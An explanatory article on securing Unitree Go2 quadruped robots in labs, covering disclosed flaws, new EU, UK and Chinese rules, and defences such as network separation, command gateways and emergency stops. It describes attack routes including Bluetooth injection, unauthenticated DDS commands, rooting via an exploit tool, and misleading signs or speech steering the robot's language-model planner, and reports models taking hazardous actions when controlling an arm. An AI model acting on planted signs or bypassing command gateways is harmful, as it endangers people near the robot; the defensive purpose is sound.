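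Several of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Most work for Alias Robotics, which developed CAI and the Robot Immune System, a defensive product that the paper says should evolve to use AI. European funding for that product helped pay for the research. Another author's employer, IOActive, sells security assessments of robots. Laflamme and Peng also took part as outside collaborators. The lawnmower's missing password is still a real flaw, but the commercial interests are a reason to be sceptical of the paper's call for AI-based defences, which it did not test. Unique credentials and a login would have prevented the fleet-wide attack without AI.

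The researchers contacted all three makers. Hypershell seemed less receptive than Unitree, which has a response centre. It replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The researchers chose not to request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws because they think the system does little to get products repaired. People who search for these robots in a CVE database will therefore find none of this work, and might conclude that the robots are safe.

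Makers can use the same tools to test a robot before they sell it. If an agent can find an open root login in an afternoon, makers have much less excuse for selling a robot with one.

### What the law now requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products containing software, began to apply to makers on 11 September 2026. A company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. This duty also covers products sold before that date. It does not cover flaws that only researchers have demonstrated, so on present evidence the Go2's volume flaw would not have to be reported.

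The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers must then ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and have a policy for handling reports from researchers. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that refused all reports, as Hypershell did, would have trouble selling in Europe. The main duties will not apply to a Go2 that a laboratory already owns unless somebody substantially modifies it after that date. The Act also exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security, which could include military versions of the Vision 60.

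Since August 2025, makers of internet-connected wireless products, including robots, have had to protect networks and personal data to sell those products in the EU. From January 2027, a new machinery regulation will also require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. This requirement addresses the hijacking of a quadruped more directly than most privacy law does.

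Britain has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products since April 2024. It also requires makers to publish a contact for security reports and say how long they will provide updates. The default login that Huang and colleagues found on a Go2 seems to conflict with the password ban, at least for robots sold to consumers.

Since September 2021, Chinese law has required makers in China, including Unitree, to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. A foreign researcher who reports a flaw to Unitree should therefore expect the Chinese government to receive the details, possibly months before owners receive a repair. The law also restricts people in China from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

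The main American measure is the FCC's July 2026 restriction on new foreign-made robots. It depends on where a company makes its robots, not how well it secures them, so it does not address the Vision 60's open control page. It also does not require Unitree to repair the robots already in American laboratories.

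## What a laboratory can do itself

Suppose a robotics group owns a Go2 EDU with an extra Nvidia computer. That computer runs ROS 2 and a planner, which sends spoken or typed orders to a hosted language model and turns the replies into movement commands. The robot shares the university's Wi-Fi with the group's laptops, and one student has Unitree's app on her phone. Visitors talk to the robot, its Bluetooth reaches the corridor, and students borrow it at weekends.

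The group cannot rewrite Unitree's software, but it controls nearly everything around the robot. It can take seven measures, each requiring between an hour and several weeks of work. Hardly anyone has published a test of these measures on a Go2 EDU, so the argument for most of them is based on how the known attacks work.

### Updates and passwords

Updating a Go2's firmware past version 1.1.8 fixes the best-known flaw that can be attacked from nearby, the Bluetooth injection flaw reported by AHA!. The update does not secure the service that lets outsiders run their own programs on the robot, which NVD lists as vulnerable on the EDU edition even in version 1.1.11. The group will also need to ask Unitree which release contains which fix.

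An update can change how the robot behaves or undo an unlock, so the group should install updates between experiments and record the version. Sabouri advises keeping an offline archive of firmware known to work. The group should calculate a strong checksum for each file when it downloads it, so it can later check whether anyone has altered the copy.

A group can change the factory passwords on the Nvidia computer in minutes, or replace them with login keys. Changing the password on the robot's main computer may be harder. The default password worked for Huang and colleagues, but the University of Southampton could not get a password for its Go2. A group that can log in should change the password, then restart the robot to check that none of the group's own scripts relied on the old one.

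For this robot, Sabouri's advice to list every exposed network service is more useful than his claim that proper authentication is the most valuable single improvement for any quadruped. That claim is doubtful here because an intruder on the same network can send DDS commands without logging in. Many scanning tools check only TCP ports by default, while DDS normally uses UDP, so a scan could show no problems and still miss the most dangerous service.

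### Hacking the robot to turn off Bluetooth

Once the robot has its Wi-Fi details, it no longer needs the Bluetooth setup service. Turning the service off would stop an attacker in the corridor from exploiting it, even through a flaw nobody has published yet. The group would lose only the ability to change the Wi-Fi settings from a phone.

Sabouri and Mayoral-Vilches both recommend this, but neither explains how to do it on a Go2, and doing so probably requires a login on the main computer. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." His company sells robot security, but Southampton's experience supports his claim.

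Laflamme and Peng got their login by installing firmware 1.1.7, an old version, and attacking it with UniPwn. A group that did the same could then turn off Bluetooth, but the robot would still have several known flaws unless the group updated the firmware. The update may close the login and turn Bluetooth back on.

Such changes may not last. The G1's reporting program, for example, restarted after researchers stopped it. CIIRC also notes that Unitree's warranty excludes robots that owners have modified without permission. A group that studies walking probably should not accept these risks, though a security group with a spare robot might.

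Switching the robot off and locking up its battery is a simpler way to get most of the benefit. If the group uses the robot ten hours a week, attackers cannot reach it by radio or over the network for the other 158 hours, or 94 per cent of the week. This does not protect the robot during a demonstration, when the building is full of strangers.

### A network of its own

A laboratory can move the robot off the university's network in an afternoon with a spare router. The group connects the robot, the Nvidia computer and one or two laptops to the router and blocks all traffic to and from everything else. Someone with a campus password or stolen access to Unitree's cloud can then no longer reach the robot. The block also stops the robot from sending reports to Unitree over that connection.

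Sabouri schedules network separation for months 3 to 12 of his programme, presumably because he has organisations with many robots and networks in mind. A laboratory with one Go2 should do it in the first week. He also considers a single shared Wi-Fi password inadequate for safety-critical work and prefers individual logins. The Go2 may not support individual logins, since its setup process passes on only a network name, a password and a country code. The next best option is a long random password that the group uses nowhere else.

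The block stops the planner from reaching its language model over the internet. CIIRC suggests running the model on a local computer. That keeps camera images in the building but could make the robot more dangerous, because in Alt's tests the downloadable models took more hazardous actions than the others when controlling a robot arm. For many groups, a better compromise is a proxy, a program that relays approved traffic, that allows connections only to the model's provider.

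Three other routes remain open:

- The student's phone moves between networks, so it could still bring the robot an altered program of the kind in NVD's *CVE-2026-27510 Detail*. A phone reserved for the robot would help.
- A Go2 with a 4G module has its own way out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the cellular modem in their robot lawnmower bypassed the local network's controls, and that the owner had no documented way to disable it. The group should remove the SIM card if there is one.
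- Bluetooth, the USB port and people talking to the robot do not depend on the network at all.

CIIRC recommends recording a robot's traffic from its first start. A laboratory could also check the router's log of blocked connections to see where the Go2 tries to send data. For very sensitive sites, Mayoral-Vilches concludes that only a completely offline G1 can be trusted not to leak data, although the robot loses some of its functions offline.

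### A gateway for commands

Even when the robot is on a separate network, a hijacked laptop or a manipulated planner can still send it any command. A gateway, a program that all commands must pass through, prevents this by forwarding only permitted commands. For this robot, those might include standing, sitting, and walking at up to 0.5 m/s, but not jumping, switching obstacle avoidance on or off, or using the service that installs new programs.

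The group can use existing tools for some of this work. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) describes a framework that intercepts messages between ROS programs. The user lists the topics to watch, the type of message expected on each and what the monitor should do with it. A script then generates the monitors, which compare each message with a formal rule. The 2024 version added support for services, in which one program sends a request and another replies. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends monitoring and enforcement to ROS 2 actions, which are longer tasks such as driving to a place.

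The gateway's position matters more than its software. In a Go2, the Nvidia computer is on the robot's internal network and can communicate directly with the main computer. If the planner and the gateway both run on the Nvidia computer, an attacker who takes it over through the planner can bypass the gateway. The group could move the planner to a desktop computer and use the Nvidia computer only as the gateway. The extra wireless delay hardly matters because the planner already waits for a language model. The robot's own Wi-Fi must not offer a second way in, so the group could connect it to a router that nothing else uses.

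A gateway can also adjust a command instead of refusing it. Sabouri describes control barrier functions, which make the smallest change that keeps the robot in a safe state. Let d be the distance to an obstacle and 0.5 m the closest approach allowed, so the safety margin is h = d − 0.5. If the robot drives straight at a stationary obstacle at speed v, the margin shrinks at the rate v. The rule

v ≤ γh

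lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. With γ = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 0.75 m/s from 2 m away, at 0.25 m/s from 1 m, and not at all from 0.5 m. The gateway passes on whichever is lowest: the speed requested, this limit or the fixed cap of 0.5 m/s. It needs honest distance readings to do so, and a real robot also needs room to brake.

Many attacks remain possible with a gateway in place. An attacker can make the robot block a fire exit using only permitted commands, so a guardrail that takes the building's layout into account is still worth having. Somebody who gets root access through Bluetooth or USB bypasses the gateway. The main drawback is that a gateway hinders research into walking, because software that commands the joints directly cannot work through one that allows only slow walking.

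### Watching for intruders

Intrusion detection looks for signs of an attack in network traffic or in the robot's behaviour. Many research systems learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic differs from it. Sabouri's survey includes a system for ROS 2 with a reported accuracy of 97.1 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent. If such a system made one decision a second for an eight-hour day, it would raise about 518 false alarms (28,800 × 0.018), and staff in a university laboratory would stop reading them within days.

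The training data make the problem worse. ROSPaCe, a large public set of ROS 2 attack data, comes from a system called the Smart Passenger Center, not from a legged robot. According to *Securing Swarms* (2025), 78 per cent of the records in ROSPaCe are attacks. A detector that labelled every record an attack would be right 78 per cent of the time on that data, but almost always wrong in a real laboratory, where attacks are rare.

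A quadruped produces unusual traffic even when nothing is wrong, because its messages follow the rhythm of its steps and change abruptly when it slips or reaches a staircase. Sabouri found no public quadruped dataset for training a detector, and he advises operators to treat alarms from machine-learning systems as "advisory rather than authoritative".

Separating the network makes detection much easier. If only four devices belong on it, a fifth is suspicious, and so is any attempt by the robot to contact a new address. Two fixed rules on the router can detect both, with few false alarms and no training data. The rules would not detect an attack that uses a misleading poster, because the resulting commands come from the group's own planner. They could also miss a Bluetooth attack, which need not touch the organisation's network, according to Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-76639 & CVE-2026-76640*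 (2026), a security company's guide to the G1 flaws.

### A stop outside the robot's software

An independent emergency stop limits what an attacker can do with the robot's legs, though it doesn't keep attackers out. It has to work without the language model, the main computer and the Wi-Fi. Telling the robot to stop relies on the language model, and the phone app relies on the main computer and the Wi-Fi. Unitree's handheld controller is convenient for stopping the robot after an ordinary mistake, but it still depends on the robot's software to carry out its commands.

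Huang and colleagues' description of the Go2's hardware includes battery and power management but no separate stop circuit. A laboratory would probably have to fit a radio-controlled switch between the battery and the rest of the robot, which could affect the warranty. It would then have to decide whether the switch should cut the power when it loses its radio signal. If it does, anyone who jams the signal can make the robot collapse, but if it doesn't, jamming disables the stop.

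Cutting the power also makes the robot fall. Sabouri cites an experiment in which uncontrolled falls ended at about three times the impact speed of controlled descents, and so with roughly nine times the energy. On a flat floor, a Go2's fall is still usually less dangerous than leaving the robot running, but the group should keep it off stairs while people are below. At demonstrations, a second person can also hold the robot on a short leash, which is crude but sensible because it needs no software.

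Sabouri recommends written procedures for putting the robot in a safe posture before disconnecting it, if there is time, and for preserving its logs. Simply cutting the Wi-Fi may leave a compromised robot walking with nobody in control. The group should practise these procedures.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Attacker position it closes | What it leaves open | Cost to research | Published test on a Go2 EDU |
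|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the firmware | Corridor, for known Bluetooth flaws | Program service on the network; USB | May change behaviour or undo an unlock | No fix retested on this edition |
| Change default logins | Same network, for remote login | DDS commands, which need no login | Very little | None |
| Turn off Bluetooth | Corridor | Every other route | No Wi-Fi setup by phone; possibly the warranty | None |
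| Separate network, outbound traffic blocked | Campus network and maker's cloud | Bluetooth, phone, 4G, USB, speech and signs | Remote access; hosted models need an exception | None, though standard practice elsewhere |
| Command gateway | Hijacked laptop or planner, for forbidden commands | Harmful use of permitted commands; root access | Direct control of the joints | None |
| Intrusion detection | None, but may shorten an attack | Bluetooth attacks, planted signs | Time spent on alarms | One seller's test on a Go2, without figures |
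| Independent stop | None, but limits the harm | Filming and theft of data before the stop; falls | Hardware work; possibly the warranty | None |

A group with only one free afternoon should set up a separate network for the robot. It should also keep visitors away from the robot until it has a way to stop the machine. Turning off the robot's internal Bluetooth can wait, because locking up the battery gives much of the same protection.

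None of the measures in the table prevents a visitor from attacking the robot by talking to it or leaving a sign in front of it. The gateway limits what such an attack can achieve, and the group can limit who gives the robot orders.

### How mature the defences are

Sabouri's February 2026 survey is the most complete attempt to rate defences for quadrupeds. It uses technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (technology proven in normal use), and counts level 7 and above as ready for the field.

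Encrypted communication, authentication and network separation each score 9. Defences against false camera and laser data score about 5, and protection for operators in virtual-reality headsets scores 4 or less. The kind of monitoring program a gateway might use scores about 4 for ROS robots in general and about 2 for remotely operated quadrupeds.

These ratings are less reliable than they appear. Sabouri acknowledges that he assigned them alone. He classes 15 of his 130 sources as direct evidence from quadrupeds, 74 as research from other fields such as drones and cars, and 42 as manufacturers' documents, vulnerability records and similar material, but these counts add up to 131. He gives two examples of peer-reviewed evidence on quadrupeds, but one of them is UniPwn, which its finders published on GitHub.

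The high scores for encryption and authentication rest partly on Boston Dynamics' own description of Spot. They show that a maker can build these protections into a quadruped, but that does not help the owner of a Go2 that lacks them. The group can encrypt the link between its desktop and its gateway, but SROS2 will probably not cover Unitree's own services.

Defences that work on cars may not work on quadrupeds. One defence against false laser readings cut the success rate of attacks from 80 to 2.3 per cent on data from self-driving cars, whose sensors sit on the roof and mostly scan flat roads. A trotting quadruped tilts by 5 to 15 degrees and shakes with every step, so the same defence might raise constant false alarms. Sabouri found only one defence that had been tested on a real quadruped under remote control, and it was designed to cope with communication delays of up to half a second,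 not to resist false commands.

For threats without a mature defence, he advises operators to write down which risks they accept and how they will limit them. For this group, that could be a page of rules: visitors may not give the robot orders, the robot stays on one floor, and a second person always holds the emergency stop.

### Products and free guides

The best-known security product made for robots is the Robot Immune System (RIS), from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. The company says it has validated the newest version on the Go2 "across versions" and on the G1, including traffic learning, anomaly detection and automatic firewall changes. This is a seller's claim, and the quadruped tests took place in the company's own laboratory. The company gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or list of attacks.

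According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, RIS combines antivirus, intrusion prevention and encryption, and learns to stop known and unknown attacks. The European Innovation Council lists a contribution of €2,499,875 to the project's €3,571,250 budget. Neither the description nor the funding is a test of the product.

The company's own researchers have been more critical of RIS. In their study of consumer robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call it "static, rule-based" and say it was not designed to counter attacks by AI. They may have meant an older version, since the company says the new one includes its AI agent. A group considering RIS should ask for a trial on its own Go2 and count the false alarms over a normal week. It should also ask whether installation requires a login on the main computer, because the group would then have to hack the robot first.

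Free guidance is more modest and probably more useful to a small group. CIIRC's guide gives three options for the G1 (an isolated network, offline use or altered firmware) and recommends the first for most organisations. The Robot Security Framework, which Mayoral-Vilches and others published in 2018, describes how to check a robot's hardware, network, firmware and applications in turn. Neither was written for the Go2 EDU, so a group using one has to adapt them.

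A laboratory can at least test its own work. It could use CAI, Alias Robotics' open-source agent, to look for ways into the Go2 from the campus network and then from the separate network. The group should first lift the robot's feet off the ground, and should keep the agent away from Unitree's cloud, which the laboratory doesn't own.
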